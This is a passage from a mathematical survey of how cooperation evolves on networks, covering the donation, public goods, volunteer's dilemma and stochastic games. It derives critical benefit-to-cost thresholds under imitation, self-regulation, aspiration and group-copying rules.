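The payoffs at T = 1.03 suggest why. Suppose a cooperator and a defector are neighbours and each has two cooperating neighbours. The cooperator earns 2 and the defector 2.06. At β = 3 the cooperator copies the defector in 54% of comparisons, barely more than chance. If the cooperator has three cooperating neighbours instead, the defector copies it in 94% of comparisons. At β = 100 the cooperator in the first case copies the defector more than 99% of the time, and at β = 0.01 even a third cooperating neighbour makes almost no difference.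 With moderate noise, the small advantage of defecting therefore has little effect on who copies whom, while the larger advantage of being in a cluster still has a strong effect.

The shape of the network can change this pattern. On the kagome lattice, where triangles share corners, players also have four neighbours, but the highest temptation at which cooperators survive rises steadily to 3/2 as noise decreases. Szabó and colleagues found similar behaviour on other lattices where overlapping triangles connect the whole population. When they grouped players into separate cliques of four, which also contain many triangles, the results were almost the same as on the square lattice. On a line, cooperators always die out, because a cooperator at a boundary earns at most about 1 and the defector next to it earns at least T.

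Pair approximation can also be inaccurate when selection is strong. As noise vanishes on the square lattice, it predicts that cooperators survive up to T = 2, but in simulations they survive only up to T = 1. Calculations that track blocks of 2 × 2 or 3 × 3 players reproduce the peak.

The noise level itself can evolve. In Szabó, Szolnoki and Vukov (2009), *Selection of dynamical rules in spatial Prisoner's Dilemma games*, players start with different noise levels and can copy a neighbour's level as well as its strategy. If some of the initial levels allow cooperators to survive, the whole population eventually adopts one of those levels. On the square lattice, that level is close to, but not exactly, the one that produces the most cooperation.

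### Weighing one's own payoff

Under weak selection, players who give their own payoff more weight make cooperation harder to sustain. Wang and Szolnoki point out that studies with intermediate or strong selection have generally found the opposite on lattices, where reluctance to change strategy can help cooperators considerably. They argue that defectors can invade quickly, while cooperators advance slowly because they must first build a protective cluster, so reluctance slows defectors more than cooperators.

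The ring allows an exact check of how far this depends on selection strength alone. Suppose a player gives its own fitness a weight θ and divides the rest equally between its two neighbours, and fitness is exponential. At the boundary between two long stretches, comparing the chances of the two possible switches shows that cooperators advance if

e^(2β(b − 2c)) − 1 > [2θ/(1 − θ)]·e^(βb)·(1 − e^(−4βc))

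For small β this reduces to Wang and Szolnoki's threshold for two neighbours, 2(1 + θ)/(1 − θ). The table gives the critical ratio for c = 1.

| Weight on own payoff (θ) | Weak selection | β = 1 | β = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (death–birth) | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.2 | 3 | 3.4 | 3.9 |
| 1/3 (imitation) | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 4.7 | 4.1 |
| 0.8 | 18 | 6.1 | 4.2 |

As β increases, the critical ratio approaches 4 for every θ between 0 and 1. A boundary defector earns 2c more than the cooperator it might copy, and a boundary cooperator has a cooperating neighbour who earns b − 2c more than the defector it might copy. When selection is very strong, these two gaps alone determine which of the two boundary players is less likely to switch, and cooperators advance if b − 2c > 2c, or b/c > 4.

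Stronger selection therefore removes most of the harm that a large θ does to cooperators, but on a ring a larger θ never helps them, so the reversal on lattices must depend on something a ring lacks. Wang and Szolnoki's explanation fits this. On a ring, both strategies can only advance one place at a time along the same boundary, so defectors have no faster way to invade.

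## Players who learn from their own payoffs

Under every rule so far, a player can only keep its strategy or copy someone else's. People also adjust their behaviour in response to their own payoffs, even when they don't know what anyone else earns. Without copying, full cooperation no longer persists automatically, because a player can start defecting even when nobody around it defects.

### A network equation with self-regulation

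*Self-regulation promotes cooperation in social networks* (Madeo and Mocenni, 2018) gives each player v its own level of cooperation x_v, anywhere from 0 (full defection) to 1 (full cooperation). The player uses the same level with all its k_v neighbours and shifts it in whichever direction would raise its own payoff.

In the donation game, raising the level slightly costs c per neighbour for each unit of increase and brings the player nothing in return. Its payoff therefore falls at the rate k_v·c, whatever the neighbours do, and the level follows

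dx_v/dt = −k_v·c·x_v(1 − x_v)

This has the form of the replicator equation for a well-mixed population, but each player has a separate equation, and everyone ends up defecting.

Madeo and Mocenni then add a term for self-regulation. A player imagines an opponent who cooperates at the player's own level, works out how tempting it would be to defect against that opponent, and resists defection in proportion. The weight of this resistance is β_v, which has nothing to do with selection strength. Let

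g(x) = (T − R)x + (P − S)(1 − x)

be the gain from defecting instead of cooperating against someone with level x. The full equation is

dx_v/dt = x_v(1 − x_v)·[β_v·g(x_v) − (sum of g(x_w) over all neighbours w)]

The sum is the temptation that comes from the real games, and the term with β_v opposes it.

### The proof of stability

Suppose everyone is close to full cooperation. Then g is close to T − R for every player, and the bracket is close to (β_v − k_v)(T − R). Each player's shortfall from full cooperation, 1 − x_v, shrinks or grows exponentially at this rate. The neighbours' own small shortfalls alter the bracket slightly, but the bracket is multiplied by 1 − x_v, which is also small, so to first order the players don't affect one another. Full cooperation is therefore asymptotically stable if

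β_v > k_v for every player

and a single player with β_v below k_v is enough to make it unstable. Near full defection the same calculation shows that one player with β_v above k_v is enough to make that state unstable.

A stronger condition guarantees full cooperation whenever every player starts above zero. A player at exactly zero never moves. Let ρ be the larger of the two gains from defecting, T − R and P − S, divided by the smaller. The resistance is at least β_v times the smaller gain, and the temptation is at most k_v times the larger. If β_v > ρk_v for every player, the bracket is always positive and every level keeps rising. Madeo and Mocenni prove convergence with the function −Σ log x_v, which is zero at full cooperation and decreases over time everywhere else. In *Self-regulation versus social influence for promoting cooperation on networks*, Madeo and Mocenni (2020) also show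 that everyone ends up defecting if β_v < k_v/ρ for every player.

With the textbook payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, defecting gains 2 against a cooperator and 1 against a defector, so ρ = 2. If everyone has four neighbours, full cooperation is stable when β is above 4. When β is above 8, the population converges to full cooperation from any starting point where each player cooperates to some degree. When β is below 2, everyone defects.

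In the donation game both gains are c, so ρ = 1, and the equation reduces to

dx_v/dt = c(β_v − k_v)·x_v(1 − x_v)

The two thresholds coincide at β_v = k_v. They don't depend on the benefit b, so full cooperation is stable when β is large enough and unstable when it is too small, whatever the value of b/c. With c = 1, β = 5 and four neighbours, a player goes from 1% to 99% cooperation in about nine time units, whether b is 2 or 200 and whatever the neighbours do.

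### Simulations on uneven networks

In other prisoner's dilemmas the neighbours matter. Madeo and Mocenni simulated two of them, both with ρ = 2. In one, defecting gains 2 against a cooperator and 1 against a defector. In the other, it gains 1 against a cooperator and 2 against a defector. The table shows what the equation implies for a player with ten neighbours who all cooperate fully or all defect fully.

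| Gain from defecting against a cooperator / a defector | β | All neighbours defect | All neighbours cooperate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 / 1 | 8 | Cooperates fully if it starts above 25% | Defects |
| 2 / 1 | 12 | Cooperates fully | Cooperates fully if it starts above 67% |
| 1 / 2 | 8 | Defects | Settles at 75% |
| 1 / 2 | 12 | Settles at 33% | Cooperates fully |

A player surrounded by cooperators is more likely to defect if the main temptation is to exploit them, and more likely to cooperate if the main temptation is to avoid being exploited.

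The simulations used 500 random networks in which every pair of players was equally likely to be linked, and 500 scale-free networks, which have a few hubs. Each network had 100 players and a mean degree of 10. All players had the same β, between 0 and 20, and started at random levels of cooperation. As β rose, fewer players defected fully. The population split into full cooperators and full defectors when exploiting cooperators brought the larger gain, but many players settled at partial cooperation when the gains were reversed. More players cooperated than the condition β > ρk guarantees. The populations took longest to settle at intermediate values of β, when the first small groups of cooperators appeared.

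At β = 15 on the scale-free networks, players with few neighbours cooperated and hubs defected. The theory requires this at the extremes, since with ρ = 2 a player with seven neighbours or fewer must end up cooperating and one with more than 30 must end up defecting. In the 2020 simulations, with 1,000 players and β = 5, scale-free networks had the highest average level of cooperation and regular networks usually had the lowest. Madeo and Mocenni conclude that uneven networks promote cooperation, which is true of the average level but not of full cooperation, because full cooperation is stable only if β exceeds the degree of the largest hub.

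### Does self-regulation explain cooperation or assume it?

In the donation game, the self-regulation term seems to assume cooperation. Without it everyone defects, and with a large enough weight β everyone cooperates, even if b is zero and cooperating benefits no one. Nothing in the model determines β; players don't learn it, and selection doesn't act on it. Madeo and Mocenni (2020) note that self-regulation has costs, perhaps in proportion to β, but the payoffs don't include them.

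The description of the term as a game that players play against themselves is also misleading. A player who really met a copy of itself β times, in addition to its k neighbours, would earn β(b − c)x from those meetings. Raising its level would then pay if β(b − c) > kc, or

b/c > 1 + k/β

With four neighbours and β = 4, the critical ratio would be 2. In Madeo and Mocenni's term, the imaginary opponent's level stays fixed when the player's own level changes. The slope is therefore −c instead of b − c, and a minus sign then turns this into a push towards cooperation.

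Madeo and Mocenni take the tendency to cooperate from the literature rather than deriving it, citing the view that people have an innate inclination to cooperate even against their rational self-interest, and earlier work on self-regulation in animal societies. They interpret β as a player's awareness of the value of cooperation, and the condition β > k as a contest between that awareness and social pressure. In the donation game, this pressure is the cost of helping k neighbours. *Modeling pluralism and self-regulation explains the emergence of cooperation in networked societies* also connects self-regulation with "civicness", the extension of the willingness to cooperate to public life. On this reading, the model is best at showing how an existing inclination spreads through a network, which it can do only if the two gains from defecting differ.

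In *Consensus towards Partially Cooperative Strategies in Self-Regulated Evolutionary Games on Networks*, Madeo and Mocenni (2021) apply the approach to the stag hunt and to the game of chicken, which has the same structure as the snowdrift game. They find a globally stable state of partial cooperation in these games.

### Helping more when things go well

Utkovski, Stojkoski and colleagues (2018), in *Promoting cooperation by preventing exploitation*, study players who are more willing to help others the better they have done so far. Biologists call this generalized reciprocity, and experiments have found it in rats, monkeys, dogs and people. Players don't need to remember who did what.

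In each round, every player asks one random neighbour for help. The neighbour agrees with probability p, in which case it loses c and the asker gains b. A player's p is an increasing, S-shaped function of its accumulated payoff. A player receives z requests per round on average, where z is the sum of 1/(neighbour's number of neighbours) over all its neighbours. Players whose neighbours have few others to ask get more requests. The average of z across the network is always 1.

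If a player loses on average, its accumulated payoff falls, so it helps less often, which cuts its costs until it breaks even. A player that gains on average helps more often until it always helps. In the long run, each player therefore either breaks even or always helps and comes out ahead, so nobody is exploited.

If everyone always helps, a player receives b per round and pays c·z. Full cooperation can last only if this is not a loss for anyone, so

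b/c ≥ z_max

where z_max is the largest z in the network. Utkovski and colleagues prove that this is also sufficient when b is larger than c. Suppose the condition holds but some players help less than always, and consider the one who helps least. It breaks even, which is possible only if its neighbours help no more often than it does and its z equals b/c. The same must then be true of its neighbours, of their neighbours, and so on through the whole network. But then every z would be above 1, although the average is 1.

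On a regular network every z is 1, so full cooperation requires only that b exceed c, however many neighbours each player has. On a line of four players, the inner two have z = 1.5, so the critical b/c ratio is 1.5, compared with 4 under death–birth updating with weak selection. On a star with ten leaves, the hub has z = 10. At b = 3 and c = 1, the leaves always help, and the hub helps 30% of the time and breaks even.

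These thresholds are calculated from average payoffs. In simulations with 100 players and a mean degree of 8, players who responded to their actual, random payoffs behaved almost the same in the long run as players who responded to average payoffs. With 1,000 players, scale-free networks needed the highest ratio for full cooperation, but at ratios only slightly above 1 they had more players who always helped than the other irregular networks did.

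The thresholds are low partly because everyone in the model follows the same rule and nobody can switch to another. On a regular network of helpers, a player who never helped would earn b per round while the helpers would earn about b − c, so defection would spread if players copied those who earned more. Utkovski and colleagues say that they do not consider competition between strategies, and they assume that evolution has already produced the rule.

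If some players always defect, the others still help every time as long as b/c is at least z multiplied by d/q for each of them, where d is the player's number of neighbours and q is how many of those are not defectors. On a regular network with eight neighbours, the threshold is 8/7 if no player has more than one defecting neighbour, and 2 if some have four.

If players give older payoffs less weight, the accumulated payoff stays finite, so p never reaches 1 and full cooperation is no longer a resting point. With a standard S-shaped (logistic) curve on a regular network, b = 2 and c = 1, players help 99.995% of the time if payoffs lose 10% of their weight each round, but only 84% if they lose half. Discounting older payoffs also makes exploitation possible when b/c is low. *Cooperation dynamics of generalized reciprocity in state-based social dilemmas* (Stojkoski, Utkovski and colleagues,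 2018) extends the results with full memory to other games, including the snowdrift game.

### Trying both actions

*Instability of Defection in the Prisoner's Dilemma Under Best Experienced Payoff Dynamics* (Arigapudi, Heller and Milchtaich, 2020) models cooperation in a large well-mixed population. A player who revises its strategy cooperates m times and defects m times, each time with a new random opponent, and then adopts the action with the higher average payoff.

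Suppose the player meets j cooperators while cooperating and i cooperators while defecting. In the donation game its total payoffs are jb − mc and ib, so it chooses cooperation if

(j − i)b > mc

If nearly everyone defects, the player will usually meet only defectors and choose defection. Occasionally it meets one cooperator while cooperating, which makes cooperation look better if b > mc. With a small share p of cooperators, this happens with probability of about mp. Since mp is larger than p when m is at least 2, cooperation spreads. Full defection is therefore unstable if

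b/c > m

and stable if b/c is below m. The condition looks like the death–birth rule b/c > k, but here m is the number of trials, and the players have no fixed neighbours.

Full cooperation is not even a resting point. If everyone cooperates, a player who tries both actions earns b from defecting and b − c from cooperating, so everyone who revises switches to defection. The population instead settles in between. When b/c > m, the player chooses cooperation exactly when it met more cooperators while cooperating than while defecting. The two sets of opponents come from the same population, so by symmetry the chance of this is below one half. The share of cooperators p follows

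dp/dt = (chance of meeting more cooperators while cooperating) − p

and Arigapudi and colleagues prove that for any m of at least 2, all mixed populations approach the same share, between 28% and 50%. Solving the equation for several values of m gives:

| Trials of each action | Critical ratio for cooperation to persist | Long-run share of cooperators |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | 0% |
| 2 | 2 | 28% |
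| 3 | 3 | 33% |
| 5 | 5 | 37% |
| 10 | 10 | 41% |

A player who tries each action once will see cooperation do better only if they meet a cooperator while cooperating and a defector while defecting. If a fraction p of the population cooperates, this happens with probability p(1 − p), which is less than p, so cooperation dies out.

The players cooperate because they mistakenly credit cooperation for payoffs that came from luck with opponents. They make this mistake less often with more trials, so the b/c ratio required for cooperation rises with the number of trials, m. For any given b/c, enough trials lead to full defection.

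Arigapudi and colleagues compare their model with a survey of 29 laboratory sessions of one-shot prisoner's dilemmas, in which people cooperated 37% of the time on average. With two or three trials, which they consider realistic, the model predicts a cooperation rate of 24% to 33% in games where cooperation persists and zero elsewhere. The fit is loose, since in about half of the sessions the loss from cooperating with a defector was large enough for two trials to lead to full defection. The model better predicts how behaviour varies between games. As predicted, people cooperated less when that loss was larger, and the gain from exploiting a cooperator made no difference.

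### Switching when disappointed

Under an aspiration rule, a player has a target payoff A and tends to switch strategy when it earns less than that. Consider a large well-mixed population with b = 3, c = 1 and A = 1, in which players always switch when they earn less than A and never otherwise. Cooperators earn 3x − 1 on average and defectors earn 3x, where x is the share of cooperators. As long as x is at least 2/3, everyone earns at least A and nobody switches. A few defectors in a cooperative population therefore neither spread nor disappear, so full cooperation is a rest point but not asymptotically stable. If errors push x below 2/3, cooperators become dissatisfied and start to defect, while defectors remain satisfied. The share of cooperators then falls to 1/3, below which defectors become dissatisfied too.

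With a target above b − c, even full cooperation disappoints everyone, and it isn't a resting point at all.

Theorists usually assume that players switch with probability 1/(1 + exp[s(π − A)]), where s is the selection strength, so they switch less often as their payoff π rises. Cooperators switch more often than defectors in any mixture because they earn c less. In the long run, equal numbers switch in each direction, so cooperators make up less than half of the population whatever b/c is. In the example above, their long-run share is 40% at s = 1 and 33% at s = 10. If the target A is so high that everyone is dissatisfied, players switch almost regardless of payoff and the share is close to one half. If A is far below anything a player could earn, the share is 1/(1 + e^(sc)), which is 27% at s = 1 and nearly zero at s = 10.

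Foster, Knight and Krapohl (2026), in *The Cooperation Ceiling*, compare learning from one's own payoffs with copying others in finite well-mixed populations where players sometimes switch strategy at random. They prove that under a broad class of copying rules, including pairwise comparison and the well-mixed form of birth–death updating, the average share of cooperators cannot exceed one half if every defector always earns more than every cooperator. If all payoffs were equal, the average would be exactly one half by symmetry. Higher payoffs for defectors make steps towards cooperation less likely and steps towards defection more likely, so the average can only fall. The theorem does not contradict the results for death–birth updating on networks, because cooperators in a cluster there can earn more than some defectors.

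Foster and colleagues then test whether players who look only at their own payoffs can do better. In their public goods game, N players can pay into a pot that is multiplied by r and divided equally among them, so a contributor gets back r/N of what they put in. Aspiration rules, which use only a player's own payoffs, never took cooperation above one half when r was below N, but did so in 90% of the parameter settings with r above N. Under the two copying rules, average cooperation never exceeded one half, even with r above N.

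When r is above N, a player earns more by contributing, so there is no longer a dilemma. Copying still fails to sustain cooperation, because everyone shares the pot equally and those who contributed nothing earn the most. Learning from one's own payoffs therefore corrects a mistake that copying causes, but it does not sustain cooperation that lowers the individual's own payoff. Aspiration rules also had only a small advantage in large groups, raising cooperation only slightly above one half in simulations with 100 players.

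Foster and colleagues found a clearer effect for introspection, in which a player compares its payoff with what it would earn if it alone switched. Cooperation then crosses one half exactly at r = N. In the donation game, a player with k neighbours always earns kc more by defecting than by cooperating, so under introspection it cooperates a fraction 1/(1 + e^(skc)) of the time, regardless of b or what the others do. With four neighbours, c = 1 and s = 1, it cooperates 1.8% of the time.

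A network also doesn't help cooperation under an aspiration rule when selection is weak. Death–birth updating relies on clusters of similar neighbours to support cooperation, and copying creates these clusters even if payoffs have no influence. Under an aspiration rule with no influence from payoffs, each player switches at the same rate regardless of its neighbours, so no clusters form. Cooperators and defectors then have the same average number of cooperating neighbours, so if each has k neighbours, a cooperator earns on average kc less than a defector. To first order in s, the long-run share of cooperators on a regular network is 1/2 − skc/8, which is below one half for every benefit-to-cost ratio.

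## Group games and games that change with behaviour

In the donation game, players meet in pairs, and the payoffs for each combination of choices stay fixed. Many real dilemmas lack one or both of these features. Fishing crews, for example, share a stock as a group, and overfishing reduces the next year's catch. Changing the game in these ways while keeping the same copying rules moves the thresholds, and can make full cooperation stable under rules that never favour it in the donation game.

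### Paying into a common pot

In the public goods game, each cooperator contributes c to a pot, and all n players share r times the total equally. This multiplication factor r is different from the assortment r in Hamilton's rule. If everyone contributes, each player earns (r − 1)c, so the group gains whenever r is above 1.

A contributor gets back rc/n from its own contribution of c, so contributing lowers its payoff by c(1 − r/n), whatever the others do. With n = 5, r = 3 and c = 1, five contributors earn 2 each. If one stops contributing, it earns 2.4 and the other four earn 1.4.

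In a large well-mixed population where groups form at random, cooperators and defectors have equally many contributing co-players on average. The replicator equation is therefore

dx/dt = −c(1 − r/n)·x(1 − x)

Full cooperation is unstable if r is below the group size n. If r is above n, full cooperation is asymptotically stable, but there is no longer a dilemma.

### Groups on a network

On a network, the usual assumption is that every player organises one game with all its neighbours. A player with k neighbours then takes part in k + 1 games with k + 1 members each, and a contributor pays c in every one. Wang, Zhou and colleagues worked out the critical r for their two-dial imitation rule under weak selection, on networks that look the same from every position. In a large population the thresholds are

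- k + 1 under pairwise comparison
- (k + 1)²/[k + 3 + (k − 1)γ] under death–birth updating

where γ is the clustering coefficient, the chance that two neighbours of a player are also neighbours of each other.

| Neighbours | Pairwise comparison | Death–birth, no triangles | Death–birth on a lattice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5 | 3.6 | 3.6 (square lattice, γ = 0) |
| 6 | 7 | 5.4 | 4.5 (six-neighbour lattice, γ = 0.4) |
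| 8 | 9 | 7.4 | 5.8 (square lattice with diagonals, γ = 0.43) |

The group size is k + 1, so a network under pairwise comparison supports cooperation no better than random groups do. Wang, Perc and Szolnoki (2024) reached the same threshold by pair approximation in *Evolutionary dynamics of any multiplayer game on regular graphs*. Under death–birth updating, contributors can spread even though contributing lowers their own payoff.

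Triangles did not affect the donation game because a player's payoff in that game depends only on its own strategy and those of its neighbours. In a group game, the payoff also depends on the neighbours' neighbours, who contribute to the same pots. Under weak selection with death–birth updating, the outcome of the donation game depends only on random walks of at most two steps, whose chance of returning to their start is the same on every network with k neighbours per player. The group game also depends on three-step walks, which can return to their start only by going round a triangle. Under pairwise comparison, the rival is one step nearer, so three-step walks no longer matter and γ has no effect.

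Triangles help cooperators because the same few players then meet in several games, and more of what a cluster contributes stays inside it.

### When attending to one's own payoff helps

In the donation game, players who give weight to their own payoff make cooperation harder to sustain. Wang, Zhou and colleagues found that group games can reverse this. The reversal happens when γ is below

(k² + k + 2 − 2N)/[(N − 1)(k − 1)]

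Defectors easily exploit clusters of cooperators in group games on weakly clustered networks, so it is better if cooperators keep their strategy.

The reversal matters little because it occurs only when both thresholds exceed the group size, so that contributing already pays for the individual. Since γ cannot be negative, the reversal requires N to be less than (k² + k + 2)/2, which for 100 players means at least 14 neighbours each. With 15 neighbours and no triangles, the critical r is 19.5 under death–birth updating and 18.9 under pairwise comparison, both above the group size of 16. The same is true of every reversal, because in a finite population the threshold for pairwise comparison is (k + 1)(N − 1)/(N − k − 1), which is always more than k + 1, and the death–birth threshold is then higher still. As long as there is a dilemma, ignoring one's own payoff remains best for cooperation.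 With 15 neighbours and γ = 0.5, the death–birth threshold falls to 12.6.

### One volunteer is enough

In a public goods game every contribution adds the same amount. In a volunteer's dilemma, a single cooperator pays c and thereby provides b to everyone in the group, and further volunteers add nothing. Peña, Wu and colleagues (2016), in *Evolutionary Games of Multiplayer Cooperation on Graphs*, studied this game under death–birth updating, with each player's payoff coming from one game with all its neighbours. By pair approximation, a single cooperator is more likely to take over than a single defector if

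b/c > k(k + 1)(k − 2)/[(k − 1)² − (k − 1)^(1−k)]

With four neighbours this is about 4.5, slightly below the 5 that a well-mixed population requires.

Full cooperation is much harder to keep stable. When nearly everyone volunteers, a defector fails to receive b only if all its neighbours also defect. In the same approximation, the defector that competes with a volunteer has only defecting neighbours with probability 1/[k(k − 1)^(k−1)], so full cooperation is asymptotically stable only if b/c exceeds k(k − 1)^(k−1). This threshold is 12 with three neighbours and 108 with four, and in a well-mixed population no value of b/c is high enough.

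The figure of 4.5 also depends on the network having no loops. Peña and colleagues ran ten million simulations per setting with 100 players. Their approximation fitted random regular networks well, but on lattices and rings with six or more neighbours per player, cooperation needed a higher ratio than in a well-mixed population.

### Punishing defectors

Wang, Perc and Szolnoki added a third strategy to the public goods game. A punisher contributes like a cooperator and also pays an amount a for each defector in its group, and each of those defectors loses a fine f. Players update by pairwise comparison. Under this rule the network alone does not affect cooperators, so any effect on them must come from the punishers.

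In a well-mixed population full defection stays stable however large the fine, because a few punishers among defectors must pay to punish nearly everyone they meet. On a network punishers form clusters, and defectors die out if

f > [(k + 1)/3]·[c(1 − r/(k + 1)) + ka] − a

With four neighbours, r = 3, c = 1 and a = 0.7, the fine must exceed 4.6. Everyone then contributes, some as punishers and some as ordinary cooperators. Without defectors, these two types earn the same, so their shares change only by chance. If the punishers happen to disappear, defectors can invade again.

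### Copying successful groups

Players may notice which groups do well rather than which individuals do. In *When groups attract* (Wang, Yi and colleagues, 2026), each player belongs to h groups of g members. To update its strategy, a player picks one of its groups and then copies a member of that group, possibly itself. Success can influence the choice of group, member, or both.

Defectors earn more than cooperators within a group, but groups with more cooperators earn more on average. Choosing members by success therefore favours defectors, and choosing groups by success favours cooperators. For large populations in which two players share at most one group, an approximation gives these thresholds for r:

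| What success influences | Critical r | With two groups of four |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of member only | g | 4 |
| Choice of group and member | gh(g + 1)/[h(g + 1) + g − 1] | 3.1 |
| Choice of group only | gh/(h + g − 1) | 1.6 |

When players copy from successful groups, r > 1 is still not enough to make full cooperation stable, because cooperators also contribute to their other groups, which lowers the average payoff of the group being compared.

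These thresholds do not guarantee that full cooperation is stable, because they only mark where cooperators average more than half the population under mutation.

Wang, Yi and colleagues also calculated exact thresholds for 12,082 small arrangements of groups with six to eight players. When success influenced only which group a player copied from, the critical r was below the average group size in 99.7% of the arrangements. This fell to 0.14% when success influenced the choice of both group and member, and to 0.02% when it influenced only the choice of member. In 24 real populations of 31 to 510 people, including networks of co-authors and email contacts, copying from successful groups always had the lowest threshold.

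When players copied the learning rule along with the strategy, choosing by group success alone became the most common of the three rules among cooperators and generally the least common among defectors. The preference was modest. In one network of co-authors, about 37% of cooperators used this rule, compared with 33% if all three had been equally common. The effect requires several groups, because choosing by group success amounts to copying at random when the whole population is one group.

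### Games that improve with cooperation

Payoffs can also depend on what the players did before. In a model by Su and colleagues, two neighbours play one of two donation games. Cooperating costs c in both games, but it gives the other player a benefit b₁ in one and a smaller benefit b₂ in the other. If both players cooperate, they play the more valuable game next. Otherwise they play the less valuable one.

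Under weak selection strategies change slowly, so each pair's game nearly always matches its current behaviour. The model then reduces to a single game:

| | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | b₁ − c | −c |
| Defect | b₂ | 0 |

A defector who breaks up a cooperating pair saves c but loses the difference Δb = b₁ − b₂. In a well-mixed population cooperators have the advantage when their share is above c/Δb, so the game is a stag hunt if Δb is greater than c. On a large regular network under pairwise comparison, Ohtsuki and Nowak's correction makes the advantage of cooperators

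xΔb − c + (Δb − 2c)/(k − 2)

Under Su and colleagues' rule, pairwise comparison favours cooperation if Δb/c > 2, whatever the individual values of b₁ and b₂. The rule compares the fixation probabilities of a cooperator and a defector. Because the advantage now rises with x, the other tests give different thresholds.

| Test | Δb/c must exceed | With four neighbours | Well-mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
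| Full cooperation is asymptotically stable | k/(k − 1) | 1.3 | 1 |
| A single defector's fixation probability is below 1/N | 3k/(2k − 1) | 1.7 | 1.5 |
| A cooperator is more likely to take over than a defector | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| A single cooperator's fixation probability is above 1/N | 3k/(k + 1) | 2.4 | 3 |
| A few cooperators can invade full defection | k | 4 | Never |

With four neighbours, for example, a difference of 1.5c is enough to keep a cooperating population stable, but a few cooperators among defectors would not spread.

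Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Stochastic Games on Evolutionary Dynamics in Structured Populations*, showed that the rule of two needs a correction in finite populations. For 100 players the threshold is close to 2 if b₂ is 2 or 3 times c, but about 4 if b₂ is 100 times c. On a regular network of N players, comparing the two fixation probabilities gives

Δb/c > 2(N − 1 + b₂/c)/(N − 2)

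which is 2.06 for b₂ = 2c and 4.06 for b₂ = 100c. The correction is small only if the population is large compared with b₂/c as well as with the number of neighbours. The reason is the same one that makes the critical ratio negative in an ordinary donation game: in a small population, what cooperators give away goes partly to their competitors.

Under death–birth updating, a changing game lowers a threshold that is already finite. On a large regular network, a cooperator is more likely than a defector to take over if

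b₁/c > k − (k − 1)Δb/(2c)

With four neighbours and Δb = c, b₁ must exceed 2.5c, compared with 4c when the game never changes. Zhang and colleagues extended the calculation to networks of any shape. On one scale-free network with c = 1, the benefit in a fixed game must be about 9.9 to favour cooperation. If the benefit alternates between b₁ and b₁ − 1, b₁ need only exceed 6.8, so alternating between benefits of 7 and 6 favours cooperation although neither benefit does so alone. Ten million simulation runs per setting agreed closely with the theory. The changing game did not noticeably speed up the spread of cooperation.

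The same change harms cooperators in the snowdrift game, where a driver who shovels alone also gets home. A lower benefit after one-sided cooperation therefore hurts the shoveller as well as the driver who does nothing. On a large star whose leaves are linked in pairs, with Δb = c, the critical ratio falls from 8 to 5.6 in the donation game but rises from 1.13 to 1.52 in the snowdrift game.

### Links with their own environment

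Cooperation can also create conditions that reward defection. If neighbours restore a pasture together, for instance, there is more for one of them to overgraze. Betz, Fu and Masuda (2026), in *Evolutionary games on networks with negative edge-based environmental feedback*, give every link an environment that is either depleted or rich. In a depleted environment cooperating is always the better choice, and in a rich one defecting is. These are the payoffs they use:

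| | Depleted, other cooperates | Depleted, other defects | Rich, other cooperates | Rich, other defects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 5 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Defect | 3 | 0 | 4 | 2 |

Each step updates the environments of one random player's links with probability ω. Otherwise, one player updates its strategy by pairwise comparison, using average payoffs. A depleted link becomes rich with probability 0.8 if both players cooperate, 0.4 if only one does and 0.3 if neither does. A rich link becomes depleted with probabilities 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7 in the same three cases.

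If everyone cooperates, 0.3/(0.3 + 0.8) = 27% of the links are depleted in the long run, and if everyone defects, 70% are. Let m be the share of depleted links between a rare newcomer and the rest of a well-mixed population. Near full cooperation, cooperators earn 3 + 2 × 0.27 = 3.55 on average and a rare defector earns 4 − m. Near full defection, defectors earn 2 − 2 × 0.7 = 0.6 and a rare cooperator earns m. Therefore

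- full cooperation is stable if m is above 45%
- full defection is stable if m is below 60%

The value of m depends on how quickly the links adjust. If they adjust slowly, a new defector keeps the mostly rich links it had as a cooperator and can exploit them. A new cooperator among defectors keeps mostly depleted links, where cooperating does better. Neither full cooperation nor full defection is then stable. If the links adjust fast, m approaches 0.5/(0.5 + 0.4) = 56% in both cases, and both states are stable. Solving Betz and colleagues' equations at β = 5 shows that full cooperation is stable when ω is above 1/3 and full defection when ω is above about 0.38.

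Betz and colleagues call this stability test approximate because it has to assign environments to kinds of links that do not exist when everyone behaves alike. Simulations of 1,000 players who all interact support it. At ω = 0.7, populations that started with at least 40% cooperators ended in full cooperation, and those that started with at most 20% ended in full defection. When environments change more slowly, the shares of the two strategies can oscillate indefinitely. At ω = 0.05, the swings were so wide that one strategy died out by chance within a single cycle.

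Sparse networks changed the outcome and damped the oscillations. At ω = 0.7, when each player had ten neighbours, cooperation rose from every starting share, even 1%. With four neighbours, the population settled at a mixture of cooperators and defectors from every start, so full cooperation was no longer stable. A pair approximation that tracks each link's environment as well as its two players reproduced these differences, although it was less accurate on the square lattice, which has many short loops.

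### Contacts that come and go

The networks discussed so far are fixed. They help cooperators under weak selection because neighbours stay connected and become alike by copying each other. *Deterministic theory of evolutionary games on temporal networks* (Wang, Fu and Wang, 2024) removes this advantage by changing the contacts every round. In each round, active players make contact with random members of a very large population. Everyone plays with their contacts for that round and may then copy one of them by pairwise comparison.

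Under weak selection the result is a replicator equation with a corrected payoff table, which also gives a condition for evolutionary stability. The donation game fails this condition at every benefit-to-cost ratio. The reason is easiest to see if all players are equally active and have K contacts per round on average. When a cooperator and a defector compare payoffs, their other contacts are random and provide both with the same benefits. The cooperator has also paid c for each contact and given b to the defector, so it is behind by

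Kc + b

On a fixed network under pairwise comparison, the gap is only kc, because clustering offsets the benefit b. Here, a higher benefit makes cooperation harder to sustain.

In other games, full cooperation can be stable even when contacts are random. In the stag hunt with payoffs 4, 1, 3 and 2, a cooperator that compares itself with a rare defector has earned 4(K − 1) + 1, while the defector has earned 3K. Full cooperation is therefore stable if K is above 3.

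Contacts that respond to behaviour can help cooperators. In Russell, Nugent and Bara (2026), *Mean-field imitation dynamics on fast assortative networks*, each player has a level of cooperation between 0 and 1. Links adjust much faster than these levels, so the strength of a link always equals the average of its two players' levels. Strength determines how much the two interact, and therefore how much benefit and cost pass between them. Players move their levels towards those of their neighbours, and faster towards neighbours who earn more.

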